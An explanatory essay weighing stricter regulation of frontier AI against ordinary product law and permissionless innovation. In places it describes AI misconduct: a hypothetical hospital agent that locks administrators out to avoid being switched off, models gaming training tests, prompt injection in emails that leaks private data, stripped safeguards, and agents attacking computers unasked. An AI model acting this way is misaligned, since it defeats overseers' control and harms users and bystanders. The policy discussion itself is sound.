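# Should advanced AI be regulated more strictly than ordinary technology?

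## Ordinary product rules and the two risks in dispute

People disagree about whether the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models need stricter rules than most goods and software. Those who favor stricter rules argue that such a model can act harmfully on its own and can give many people the means to do great harm. Those who oppose them, or would wait, argue that new rules slow innovation, and they often cite what firms paid to comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Both sides compare AI with ordinary products, which are already subject to considerable regulation.

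### One heater, from standard to lawsuit

Ordinary product rules are the safety standards, liability for defects, recalls and consumer protection laws that cover most goods and software. An electric heater sold in the United States shows how they work together.

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) oversees about 10,000 types of product, including heaters. It does most of its work after a product goes on sale, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Product Safety Act* (2018) explains. Since 1981 Congress has required it to defer, in most cases, to "voluntary" standards that industry largely writes. The commission may impose a mandatory rule only if the voluntary standard would not reduce the risk enough, or if too few firms would follow it. In its first 46 years it issued about 40 mandatory rules and bans under its founding act.

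The CPSC's *Voluntary Standards* page lists UL 1278 as the voluntary standard for movable room heaters. It is a long list of engineering requirements that changes over time. *Standards Update Notice* (2025), from the testing company Intertek, describes a May 2025 revision under which most movable heaters will need a switch that cuts off the heating elements when the heater tips over, and makers may no longer join most of the internal wiring with twist-on connectors. Intertek will withdraw its certification reports for heaters that do not meet the new version by December 2028.

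In August 2009 a Kansas company, Vornado Air, began selling the VH101, a small space heater that cost about $30. Its label carried an ETL mark, which showed that a laboratory had tested the design against a safety standard. No government official had to approve the heater before it went on sale. Some units later overheated and caught fire. According to the CPSC's *Vornado Air Reannounces Recall of Electric Space Heaters Following Report of Death* (2018), Vornado received 19 reports of this happening, and a 90-year-old man in Minnesota died in December 2017 in a fire involving one of the heaters.

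A maker that learns of a danger like this has 24 hours to report it. According to the CPSC's *Unregulated Products*, that duty covers even "unregulated" goods, meaning those not subject to a mandatory standard or ban. Vornado reported the death in January 2018 and recalled the heater in April, offering buyers a refund or a replacement. Most recalls are formally voluntary. The commission can generally order one only after an administrative hearing, and the firm can then challenge the order in court, so the two sides usually negotiate.

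The CPSC charged that Vornado had looked into several reports of fire without alerting the commission, and the company agreed to pay a $7.5 million civil penalty (CPSC, *Vornado Agrees to Pay $7.5 Million Civil Penalty*). In *Statement of Chair Alex Hoehn-Saric Regarding Vote to Approve $7.5M Settlement Agreement* (2022), the commission's chair wrote that the company had "stayed silent" for more than three years after learning of the fire risk, and that the death was avoidable.

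Separately, under defect liability, a maker owes compensation for harm that a defect in its product causes. In Texas, a couple died after a heater from another company, Lasko, caught fire in January 2016. A jury found a manufacturing defect, probably a loose wire, and awarded the family $37 million. The Southeast Texas Record's *Wrongful death suit over house fire nets $37M verdict in Nueces County* reported the award in February 2025, nine years after the fire. Uninjured buyers can sue too. The plaintiff in *McKelley v. Vornado Air, LLC* (2023) sued two weeks after Vornado recalled about 1.75 million travel irons, seeking damages partly on the ground that an iron with a known defect is worth less than a sound one.

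This arrangement relies on accidents for much of its information. That works tolerably well when a single failure harms few people and investigators can trace it to the product. It works less well when the maker keeps quiet or the fault is slow to appear. In June 2026 Vornado recalled about 255,000 tower heaters after 32 reports of overheating. The model had been on sale since August 2013, according to the CPSC's *Vornado Air Recalls SRTH Small Room Tower Heaters Due to Fire Hazard* (2026). DREO heaters had been on sale for little more than a year when 17 reports of ignition led to a recall, according to the CPSC's *Electric Heaters* page. The regulator's strength also matters. In Consumer Reports' *The Tiny Government Agency That Protects Americans From Dangerous Products Is Broken*, former staff said they feared the commission was weaker than ever after more than a year of cuts.

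### Approval before sale

Some products face a much stricter rule, pre-release approval, under which nobody may sell a product until a regulator or an authorised tester has accepted it. Aircraft and drugs are the standard examples. Several other arrangements fall between the rules for these products and those for the heater.

Bicycle helmets are regulated more strictly than the heater. The CPSC's *Bicycle Helmets Business Guidance* sets out performance requirements, and a helmet must by law meet all of them. Under the U.S. Code's *Product certification and labeling* provisions, however, the manufacturer still generally certifies its own compliance on the basis of testing.

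A single agency can regulate some products more strictly than others. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally lets companies sell cosmetics and dietary supplements without prior approval. Microwave ovens must meet performance standards. The maker of a new drug must prove that it is safe and effective before selling it. The agency attributes these differences to the laws it enforces and the relative risks of the products.

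Aircraft approval shows how much work the strictest version involves. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guide *How it Works* describes a seven-phase process that the agency shares with manufacturers, with separate certificates for design and manufacturing. According to the FAA, certifying a new aircraft type takes five to nine years, and changes to an existing type typically take three to five. Boeing applied for approval of the 737 MAX, a modified version of an earlier airliner, in January 2012 and received it in March 2017. The five-year review missed a lethal fault even though FAA experts had tested the plane's flight controls in the air, including MCAS, the automatic system later implicated in two fatal crashes.

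Requiring approval means the search for defects starts before the first customer is at risk, but the delay harms the people who would have benefited as well as the maker. Dario Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that a drug candidate typically spends seven to eight years in the regulatory pipeline. Amodei runs Anthropic, a leading AI developer, and wants governments to treat the most capable AI models much as they treat airliners, a rule that would also cover Anthropic. AI companies are already subject to consumer law and lawsuits, so a proposal like this would move AI from one existing level of strictness to another.

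### Frontier AI and two ways it could do harm

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which a small number of developers build. For example, a model trained on tens of thousands of chips would count if it could draft contracts, write software and plan chemistry experiments, and only two or three rival models matched it at these tasks. A program that a bank trains only to spot card fraud is not frontier AI, however good it is at the job, because it has a single purpose. A model at the frontier this year may be unremarkable in two years.

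An autonomy failure occurs when an AI system takes harmful actions that neither its developer nor its user asked for. Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision, to keep its booking software running during an upgrade. Halfway through, the administrators decide to switch the agent off. Without being told to, the agent changes their passwords so that it can finish the job, and locks staff out of patient records.

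Misuse is when a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. Suppose a man with a grudge against his water company and almost no programming skill asks a model to find a weakness in the software that controls the pumps. The model does exactly what he wants. It finds a weakness and writes the code to exploit it, and a town loses its water supply.

Many problems with AI involve neither autonomy failure nor misuse. A chatbot that gets the dose of a common painkiller wrong is a faulty product in much the same sense as the heater, and the ordinary rules are relevant to it. The dispute over stricter regulation mostly concerns the other two risks, as does Amodei's proposal. It would require outside testing of models trained with more than a set amount of computing. The testers would look at cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed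 up the other three dangers.

### Why governments step in, and why timing is hard

An externality is a cost that falls on people outside a transaction, so the buyer and seller have little reason to prevent it. When a heater sets fire to a block of flats, the upstairs neighbours lose their homes because of a purchase they had no part in. Similarly, in the misuse example, the man paid the developer for access to the model, and the town's residents lost their water. Lawsuits after the harm can shift some of that cost back onto the seller.

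In *When to Regulate AI*, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman lists externalities among the standard reasons for regulation. Another is that producers know more about a technology than its buyers do (few shoppers can inspect the wiring of a heater). Governments also regulate to protect rights, for instance by banning racial discrimination even where it would be "efficient". Chesterman adds that a government may have good reasons to hold back, because a rule can constrain innovation, impose needless burdens or distort the market. Amodei favours binding rules but accepts an argument, which goes back to the economist Friedrich Hayek, that regulators often lack the information to judge complicated economic trade-offs and that their rules can then be both burdensome and ineffective.

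That shortage of information is worst when a technology is new. In 1980, David Collingridge described the resulting problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early on, a technology is easy to control, but too little is known about its harms to regulate it well. By the time the harms are clear, the technology is entrenched, and controlling it is slow and expensive. Chesterman uses the car as an example. In 1906, before cars were common on British roads, a Royal Commission studied their risks and thought the main one was the dust they threw up. Transport now produces about a quarter of the world's energy-related carbon dioxide emissions, and efforts to cut them face economic and political obstacles.

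Collingridge's dilemma does not by itself support either side, because people worried about entrenchment will read it as a reason to act early, while people worried about regulating a technology before it is well understood will read it as a reason to wait. Collingridge proposed putting less effort into prediction and more into keeping decisions flexible or reversible, though Chesterman notes that this is also hard.

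Amodei says Anthropic met the same problem when it wrote voluntary safety rules for future models. When a company sets such rules in advance, he writes, 95% of the compliance effort can easily go to requirements that turn out to matter very little, while some of the biggest risks are left out. The figure seems more an illustration than a measurement. But Amodei wants regulation, and a company can rewrite its own policy far more easily than a legislature can rewrite a statute.

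### Whether, how strictly, and when

Arguments about AI rules often treat three separate questions as one: whether to regulate at all, how strictly, and when. In 2023 and 2024, Amodei argued that governments should regulate lightly, requiring developers to disclose their safety procedures and test results, because the form of the risks was still unclear. By June 2026, Amodei thought the risks had become definite enough for mandatory testing and a government power to block a release. He supported regulation throughout, but his view of how strict it should be changed with the evidence. He also expects that still harsher measures may become necessary, but argues against adopting them yet.

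Chesterman goes further and holds that the true question for emerging technologies is "not whether to regulate, but when". Many opponents of AI-specific rules would reject that because it assumes that the case for regulating will eventually be made. Some governments have already passed binding rules for the most capable models, so the remaining dispute there is over strictness and timing.

Supporters of stricter regulation argue that autonomy failure and misuse differ from the risks of ordinary products in both size and kind, so developers should have special duties before a disaster occurs. Opponents argue that the difference is unproven or overstated, that existing law can deal with much of the harm, and that special duties would delay or prevent a great deal of useful technology. Many people hold positions in between.

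Much of the second side's objection is to regulating by default, which means treating new rules as the normal response to a new technology before anyone has shown specific harm. The term refers to where the burden of proof lies, not how strict the rules are. A legislature could regulate by default and require only a disclosure form, or it could wait for proof of harm and then require full approval before release.

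People who oppose stricter regulation of AI can still support some rules. The US National Science and Technology Council opposed sweeping rules for AI in 2016. As Chesterman recounts, it wanted to soften rules that raised compliance costs or slowed innovation, but only where doing so would not harm safety or market fairness. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes a similar pattern in British policy. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, judged in 2017 that overarching regulation of machine learning would be inappropriate, but accepted that particular uses might merit restriction. A 2022 government policy paper proposed to "regulate the use of AI rather than the technology itself" and asked existing regulators to concentrate on high-risk concerns. Under that approach, a medical regulator could keep an unsafe diagnostic tool out of hospitals,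 but the company that trained the underlying model could release the model without anyone's permission.

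## The case for stronger rules

In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argued that governments should regulate the most capable AI models themselves, not only the uses of AI. The 24 authors included academics, think-tank researchers and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They did not believe the models of 2023 could yet severely harm the public, but they thought the next generation might. They described three problems that would make regulating such models "fundamentally different" from regulating other software.

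### Three problems from 2023

Dangerous abilities can appear without anyone planning them. A model's overall error rate falls fairly smoothly as developers add data and computing power, but particular skills can improve abruptly, as happened with unscrambling words, modular arithmetic and answering questions in Farsi. Researchers disagree about how real these jumps are. Even without them, a general-purpose model can attempt far more tasks than anyone could test. Its abilities can also grow after release, when customers retrain it on their own data, connect it to other software or find better ways to phrase a request. Users found, for example, that language models gave better answers when asked to reason step by step.

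Keeping a released model safe is also difficult. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding wordings that get around the refusals. An attacker can hide instructions in an email that cause an AI assistant processing it to send the owner's private data elsewhere. Harmful requests can also look just like innocent ones. Writing propaganda takes much the same skill as writing advertising copy, and the developer often cannot tell which one a user is writing.

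AI abilities can also spread beyond a developer's control. Once a model's files are public, the model is harder to recall than an ordinary product because the developer doesn't know how many copies exist. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running a finished one cost far less. In February 2023 Meta, the owner of Facebook, let approved researchers download a language model called LLaMA. Within a week people had posted the files on several websites. The next month a Stanford team spent less than $600 adapting LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT. The team later took its version offline, partly over safety concerns, but the code for reproducing it stayed public.

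Anderljung and colleagues wanted rules to apply during development, at release and afterwards. They proposed safety standards, a duty to report to regulators and possibly licences.

### The argument in nine premises

Supporters have since added several features that they think separate a frontier model from a product with a defect. With the three problems from 2023, the argument runs as follows:

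1. A frontier model can cause, or help someone cause, far more harm than a faulty consumer product can, such as thousands of deaths or the loss of services on which a country depends.
2. Dangerous abilities can appear that the developer did not expect and did not find before release.
3. Safeguards on a released model fail against some determined users.
4. Once a model has spread, nobody can recall it.
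5. A model can act toward goals over many steps, and it can adapt to correction in ways that hide a fault.
6. Every copy of a model shares its flaws.
7. Much of the harm falls on people who neither built the model nor chose to use it.
8. Nobody can undo the worst harm.
9. AI advances faster than legislatures can write rules for it.

If all this is true, a regulator that learns mainly from accidents will learn too late, and developers should have to show that a model is acceptably safe before they release it.

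The claim about goals and correction (premise 5) is the least familiar, because an ordinary device, such as a heater with a loose wire, does nothing to stay plugged in. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei describes training a model as closer to "growing" something than building it. Engineers choose the data and the training tasks but do not write the resulting behaviour line by line. Models also behave differently in different circumstances, so a fault can stay hidden during testing.

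The concern that AI models adapt is mostly about what happens during training. A model stops learning when its training ends, as the computer scientist Konstantine Arkoudas, otherwise a critic of AI-specific rules, pointed out in *AI Risks vs the Risks of Plain Bad Code* (2024). But a developer corrects a model by training it further, and the model may learn to pass the test while keeping the fault.

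Flaws are shared (premise 6) because developers run many copies of the same model. Amodei expects that the computers used to train a powerful model could then run millions of copies of it. A thousand copies of one model would all have the same blind spot, whereas a thousand nurses hired by a hospital would not. A developer that runs all the copies on its own computers can also correct them all at once, but it loses this advantage when other people have the model's files.

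Amodei's changing views illustrate the speed of AI progress (premise 9). In January 2026 he wanted limited rules while people gathered evidence for or against stronger ones. By June he wanted mandatory testing. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he called for developers to slow the improvement of their models. By then AI was doing much more of the work of building its successors, and a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack. A law that matched his January views would have looked too weak to him by autumn. This is a reason to act early, but also to keep detailed technical requirements out of the statute. Anderljung and colleagues preferred standards that experts could revise quickly.

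Tests and incidents can provide fairly direct evidence about unexpected abilities, safeguards and how models respond to correction. The scale of possible harm is harder to establish because no frontier model has yet caused a disaster of the size premise 1 describes. Both sides therefore have to reason from measured abilities and smaller events.

### Regulating the technology as well as its uses

People can accept some of these premises and still disagree about where rules should apply. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) favors governing AI applications under existing law by default, one industry at a time. By contrast, the law professors Arbel, Tokson and Lin (2024) argue in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that governments should oversee the design, training and testing of AI systems as well as their use.

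Supporters of stronger rules argue that some risks are present wherever a system operates. Software that can infer private facts from records of people's phone use, for example, threatens privacy in any industry. They also argue that passing a separate law for each risk would be slow and would leave gaps. People also use general-purpose systems in ways that the makers tried to prevent. In one experiment, researchers spent about $200 to remove the safeguards from a Meta model that had cost an estimated $5 million to train. An official who reviews a whole system may also catch a harm that no legislator foresaw.

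Supporters of stricter rules argue that lawsuits alone would not be enough, because courts are slow and victims often cannot trace the harm to anyone. They also expect little from voluntary rules, because a company that pauses for safety may lose its lead to a competitor. They suggest that a firm might need a licence before developing a new system or using one in a new setting.

Arbel and colleagues also recommend a "maximin" strategy when nobody can put reliable probabilities on the outcomes and one of them is catastrophic. This means choosing the policy whose worst plausible result is least bad. They do not think a large-scale AI disaster is likely, but they argue that avoiding extinction can justify giving up very large benefits, partly because later generations could still choose to speed up AI development.

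The argument depends heavily on which worst cases count as plausible. Delay could also be disastrous, for instance if the world needed powerful AI to stop an exceptionally lethal pandemic. The professors reply that governments could relax the rules in an emergency, although this would help only if the necessary systems were nearly ready.

Their proposal is also very broad. It is meant to deal with biased hiring, fraud and unemployment as well as catastrophe, and requiring a licence for each new application could cover a bank's program for detecting card fraud as well as the most capable models. Anderljung and colleagues avoid much of this problem by limiting their proposal to frontier models.

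### Aircraft now, perhaps nuclear material later

Amodei argued in June 2026 that AI at its present stage is best compared to cars, airplanes and drugs. Modern economies depend on all of them, but they are "capable of killing large numbers of people if designed or operated poorly". He therefore modeled his proposed testing regime on the FAA, with a regulator that could block a release or reverse it.

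He added that the comparison might not last. Perhaps "relatively soon", the most powerful systems could look more like "weaponizable nuclear materials" and threaten humanity as a whole. He gave severe biological risks as an example, because attackers would have a strong advantage over defenders.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, would have the country treat AI now as it treats nuclear materials, dangerous pathogens and weapons systems. Federal agencies would have six months to publish a scale of AI hazard levels, with safeguards for each. The scale would be based on the Department of Energy's nuclear hazard categories and the biosafety levels that laboratories follow.

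Amodei's three examples are regulated differently. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, as helmet makers certify helmets, whereas aircraft and drugs need official approval. Drugs may be the closest match. Scientists often cannot fully explain why a drug works, so regulators rely on trials, and people who test AI models are in a similar position. But a drug trial covers a specific disease and dose, and a general-purpose model has no equivalent of either.

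Aircraft are a worse match for AI in some ways. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX after its two crashes, but they could not withdraw an AI model whose files were on thousands of private computers. The FAA also takes years to certify a new aircraft type, and several generations of AI models would be released and replaced in that time. An AI regulator could be given the FAA's powers, but it would have to work faster.

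The nuclear comparison has a different weakness. Weapons-grade uranium is scarce and hard to make, and governments can guard it. Llama 2, a leading model that Meta released in 2023, is a file of about 140 gigabytes. Arbel and colleagues note that most modern smartphones could store it. Governments can require developers to protect model files from theft, but a leaked file is much harder to control than a stolen container of uranium.

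### A weak claim and a strong claim

These comparisons support two claims. The weaker claim is that frontier AI is unlike ordinary software and belongs with aircraft, drugs and other products that governments check before sale. The stronger claim is that it is unlike anything governments have regulated, so no existing regulatory system would be adequate.

The weak claim requires only three of the nine premises. A model must be capable of severe harm (premise 1), and much of that harm must fall on outsiders (premise 7). Correction after release must also come too late, either because nobody can recall the model (premise 4) or because nobody can undo the damage (premise 8). A model without goals would meet these conditions if it gave a novice enough help to make a biological weapon. Someone who thinks autonomy failure is science fiction could therefore accept the weak claim because of misuse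 alone.

The list omits one requirement, which is that testing before release has to find a useful share of the dangers. This is in some tension with premise 2, that dangerous abilities can escape notice. If tests miss most dangers, official approval could give the public false confidence. Anderljung and colleagues propose bringing in outside experts and repeating the risk assessment when new information appears after release. That would help, but less so if the model's files had already spread.

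The strong claim is harder to defend, because most features on the list have precedents. Every 737 MAX carried the same MCAS software. A pathogen that escapes from a laboratory copies itself, and nobody can recall it.

The most likely exception is a product that behaves better during tests without anyone having designed it to. Volkswagen sold diesel cars that ran cleaner during emissions tests than on the road, but people had written software to make them do so. Regulators of aircraft and drugs have not had to deal with a product that could learn to do this in training. If that happens often in AI (premise 5) and progress is also very fast (premise 9), governments might need measures that product law rarely includes, such as limits on how quickly developers improve their models. But even some of the newer proposals have precedents. Amodei wants independent evaluators to work inside AI companies,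 and he points out that bank supervisors sometimes work this way.

Arbel and colleagues make something like both claims. They group AI with nuclear power, coal and research on deadly viruses, all of which governments already regulate, but they call existing legal doctrine "ill-equipped" for the risks of highly capable AI. Their proposed remedies include familiar ones: licences, lawsuits and treaties. The nuclear comparison likewise supports only the weak claim, because nuclear material has been under strict control for decades. Most proposals for stricter regulation need only the weak claim.

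### Faulty ordinary software

Badly written ordinary software also kills people. MCAS, the flight-control software involved in two fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, was conventional code. Arkoudas argues that the damage from conventional software errors "dwarfs" anything AI has caused, yet few people demand a law for software in general. The United States instead regulates dangerous software by industry. The FAA covers software that controls aircraft, the FDA covers software in medical devices, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission covers software in reactors.

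Arkoudas thinks AI regulators should concentrate on specific harms, just as the law forbids people to kill with knives but does not ban making them. He also warns that new technologies often provoke exaggerated fears. When railways were new, some people believed that the human body would melt at 50 miles per hour.

Comparing the total past harm from conventional software and frontier models is less informative than it seems, because the totals do not adjust for how long each has been in use or how quickly the models are improving. Conventional software has run banks, hospitals and aircraft for decades, while frontier models have been in wide use for only a few years.

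Arkoudas also approves of strict rules for software that controls aircraft and reactors, so the disagreement is about whether rules for each industry would cover the dangerous uses of a frontier model. In the earlier example of the man who attacks his water company, a regulator could make the company secure its pumps but would have no authority over the model. Anderljung and colleagues similarly argue that criminals and hostile states are much harder to regulate than a hospital or an airline. The knife example works because one attacker with a knife can kill only so many people, whereas governments restrict access to deadly viruses without waiting for a murder.

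Arkoudas is right, though, that novelty alone does not justify stricter rules. Without the claim about severe harm (premise 1), the other eight premises describe a strange product that may not be especially dangerous. Lorica considers an AI catastrophe fairly unlikely, so a preference for existing law is understandable. Anyone who thinks the odds are substantial will find existing law much less adequate.

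### Who makes the case

Some prominent supporters of regulation have money at stake. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that when Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and was describing a potential market of $30 trillion. The company has also promised "substantial financial backing" for its own policy proposals. ARI (2026), a US policy group, notes that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a blueprint for federal legislation.

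Strict rules can favour large companies, which can more easily pay for testing and lawyers. The AI researcher Andrew Ng, whom Arkoudas quotes, has accused large technology companies of stoking fears of extinction to avoid competing with freely available models. But the rules Amodei proposes would also cost Anthropic money and could stop it from releasing a product. His financial interest is a good reason to examine the details of those rules and to have outsiders repeat the company's safety tests, but it does not show that the premises are false.

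Many people outside the industry also want regulation. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects to letting AI companies police themselves. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, the journalist Timothy Noah (2026) rejects President Trump's position that no regulation is necessary, but he also does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the solution. Rubenstein (2026), in *The Myth of Inevitability*, argues that US states may have a moral duty to protect their citizens if Congress does not act.

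*Why the world must agree to regulate AI*, a June 2026 article in The Irish Times by a Financial Times columnist, defends comparing AI to nuclear weapons, citing the threats of cyberattacks and lethal pathogens, and calls for a kind of disarmament treaty between the United States and China. The columnist nevertheless expects regulation to fail because AI companies are racing one another and so are the two governments.

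## The case against regulating by default

Many opponents of new AI rules accept that frontier models carry risks, but object that governments tend to legislate before they know what a rule would prevent or what burdens it would impose. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), an article in a Harvard law journal, acknowledges that new technology sometimes needs new law, but argues that more often "the instinct to legislate outruns its justification".

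### The burden of proof

Permissionless innovation is the view that governments should allow new technology unless someone has made a strong case for restricting it. In *Permissionless Innovation*, the policy analyst Adam Thierer (2016) contrasts it with the precautionary principle, under which developers must first prove that an invention will do no harm. Few inventions could pass that test. He wrote in Reason's *Beyond Permissionless Innovation* that a strict version of the principle would have banned planes, trains and cars. All three were dangerous at first and became safer because people kept using them and learned from the failures.

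Thierer also thinks people judge new dangers badly. They worry more about plane crashes and shark attacks than about car crashes and falls from ladders, which are far more common. Newspapers, researchers who need funding and companies that sell safety products can all gain from alarm. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the White House's "AI czar" until March 2026, said fears about AI were "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026).

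In testimony to Congress in May 2025, Thierer asked whether AI would be "born free" or born in a regulatory cage. US legislators had already introduced more than 1,000 AI-related bills that year. Thierer wanted Congress to suspend most state and local AI rules for a "learning period", much as it had barred discriminatory taxes on internet access in 1998. Laws on deceptive practices, civil rights and defective products would have stayed in force.

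Thierer allows exceptions to his presumption in favour of innovation. He says precaution can make sense when a harm is highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic, and he cites uranium and bazookas as things governments rightly restrict. Supporters of stricter rules can reply that frontier AI belongs on the same list. Irreversibility is the easiest condition to meet because, as an article in Lawfare points out, policymakers may have no way to fix problems after the release of an open model (one whose files anyone can download).

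Probability and immediacy are harder to show. But a requirement of high probability is hard to reconcile with restrictions on bazookas. Most people who wanted a bazooka would probably never fire it at anybody, but governments restrict them because the few who would could kill a lot of people.

Putting the burden of proof on the public is also difficult in practice because developers hold most of the evidence. In *How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults*, Frazier (2026) defends permissionless innovation for most AI, which he calls "Boring AI", and would let governments intervene only against proven risks at the frontier. Yet he accepts that AI companies have no clear business reason to disclose some facts about training that good policy probably requires. If governments can't regulate without proof and companies don't have to disclose the evidence, the risks may never be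 proven, however dangerous the models are. So a duty to disclose fits fairly well with a presumption in favour of innovation.

### What regulators can know

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central planner could gather the knowledge an economy depends on, because millions of people each hold a little of it and much of it is local or soon out of date. Prices let people act on one another's knowledge without collecting it in one place. An official who writes detailed requirements for a new technology has no such help and must guess which dangers will matter, which tests will reveal them, and what companies will give up to comply.

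Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary set of safety commitments, is unusually good evidence for this argument because the company was writing rules for its own models, which it knew better than any regulator would. Even so, Amodei says Anthropic has several times found that 95% of compliance effort can go to requirements of little value while big risks are left out. The same problem gave him mixed feelings about SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on catastrophic AI risks.

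Legislators have little evidence about which AI rules would work. Frazier describes proposals in Utah and Washington to make AI companion services remind users at set intervals, sometimes every hour, that they are using AI. Nobody knows whether this would help, and users might learn to ignore all such notices, including important ones. Forecasting is also hard for specialists. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, note that energy forecasts underestimated solar power for more than a decade, predicting that growth would level off while the industry kept expanding by about 25% a year. Winter and Bullock expect AI to be harder to regulate well than earlier technologies.

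Hayek's argument is weaker for externalities, because market prices don't convey knowledge about them either. It is also weaker for frontier AI, because a few companies hold most of the knowledge a regulator needs, and a government can order them to share it or to admit outside testers.

That is roughly why Amodei responds to the 95% problem by supporting disclosure first and narrowly aimed tests later. He would also consider having the government license several private evaluators, which could compete to find better tests, so that no single agency would have to settle the method. This would reduce the knowledge problem, but someone would still have to decide which results are unacceptable.

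### Benefits that nobody sees

When a regulator approves a drug that kills patients, the victims can be identified and the legislature holds hearings, but the families of patients who die because a drug was delayed usually never learn that it could have helped. Officials who want to avoid blame will therefore tend to delay too much. Reason complains that dying cancer patients had to wait for the FDA's permission to try drugs that might have extended their lives.

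Losses are even harder to count when a product never appears or comes back in a reduced form. In 2013 the FDA ordered 23andMe to stop marketing health information with its $99 home genetic test, and later let it return with only limited results. Nobody knows how many customers would have learned something useful in the meantime. Thierer argues that governments prevent the best outcomes when they plan for every worst case.

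This argument is especially strong for a general-purpose technology, because delaying one model delays everything people would have done with it. *Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?*, an essay published in *Issues in Science and Technology* around 2017, warned that restricting the whole field would cause serious harm to people. AI was already helping to detect cancer and prevent aircraft collisions, and in one study a surgical robot stitched a cut intestine without human help in 60% of trials.

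Amodei accepts the argument when it comes to medicine. He expects AI to produce many better drugs, and he worries more about regulators delaying them than about regulators missing a danger. He wants agencies to prepare now to accept AI predictions in place of some animal tests, and simulated control groups in place of some patients. He therefore wants faster approval for these drugs but stricter rules for the AI models that help invent them. These aims are in some tension, since delaying a model also delays its drugs.

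How much this matters depends on the length of the delay. According to *Leviathan Waking*, an executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 set up voluntary 30-day testing of frontier models before release and stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing. If a model passes a 30-day test, its benefits arrive a month late. Society would lose far more if review took years or if a rule led companies to abandon projects. Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, argues that mandatory vetting would probably do little for security while significantly harming innovation and competition.

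The benefits of safety rules are often invisible too, because nobody can name the passengers who would have died in a crash that an aircraft inspector prevented. Holding back on regulation can also lead to harsher rules later. After Anthropic's Mythos model showed how much frontier AI could help attackers find flaws in software, some Trump administration officials suggested highly restrictive licensing. Lawfare reports that Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, wanted developers to prove that models were safe before release, as drug makers must.

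Investors also have to guess what the law will be. Brookings, a think tank, argues that uncertainty about regulation discourages investment and innovation, especially among smaller firms, even when the current rules are light. Some start-ups could therefore be better off with a clear rule than with years of argument about whether there will be one.

### Incumbents and the charge of capture

A rule can outlast the reason for it. Amodei worries, for example, that drug approval agencies might keep requiring animal tests long after software could predict the same results. Frazier wants AI laws to include sunset clauses, which make a law expire unless legislators renew it. These would help remove obsolete rules, but a useful rule could also lapse if its supporters were distracted or outvoted.

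Old rules also have defenders, and Thierer quotes Congressman Jim Cooper's explanation that "the future has no lobbyists". In several American cities, for example, taxi commissions tried to stop Uber and Lyft from competing with licensed cabs.

Regulatory capture is when an industry, or one company in it, gains control of its own regulation and uses it to keep out rivals. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He blamed the company for a "frenzy" of state regulation that was hurting start-ups. Within a week the investor Reid Hoffman publicly defended Anthropic and Amodei denied the charge (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

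Sacks repeated the charge through 2026. In March he said that Anthropic wanted a "permissioning regime", under which companies would need federal approval to release models or sell AI chips abroad. He acknowledged that its motives might be ideological rather than commercial, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative advocacy site. In August he called the idea of an AI regulator "a DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue American driving licences, and predicted long queues of models waiting for approval. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) also quotes his view that frontier AI is "too powerful to centralize".

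By September, Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, were discussing a slowdown. Sacks told them to go ahead but to stop asking for an exemption from competition law "so you can form a cartel" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He also rejected an approval process that would replace product liability.

The worry about centralisation does not depend on anyone's motives. Even if Amodei is entirely sincere, if the government creates the agency he wants and only three companies can afford to meet its requirements, those companies and the government will decide who gets to use the most powerful AI.

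Amodei responds that Anthropic tries to back rules that slow down frontier companies and give smaller ones an advantage. Many of the laws it has supported exempt companies whose revenue or training spending is below a set amount. The California and New York laws set the threshold at $500 million in annual revenue. But Frazier notes that start-ups dispute that such exemptions spare them the cost of compliance.

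Where a law sets its threshold also matters. In October 2026 Sacks attacked a bill drafted by Anthropic that would treat a model as frontier if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies, but predicted that this threshold would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. This is a real danger with any fixed threshold, because computing gets cheaper and frontier-scale training runs become routine. A legislature could fix the problem by requiring regular updates.

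Anthropic has had little control over its regulator so far. In June 2026 the US government made the company cut off allied governments' access to one of its models. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's head of AI research, blamed the "ridiculous fear mongering" of Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. LeCun may be right about the cause, but the government would probably not have treated Anthropic this way if the company had captured it.

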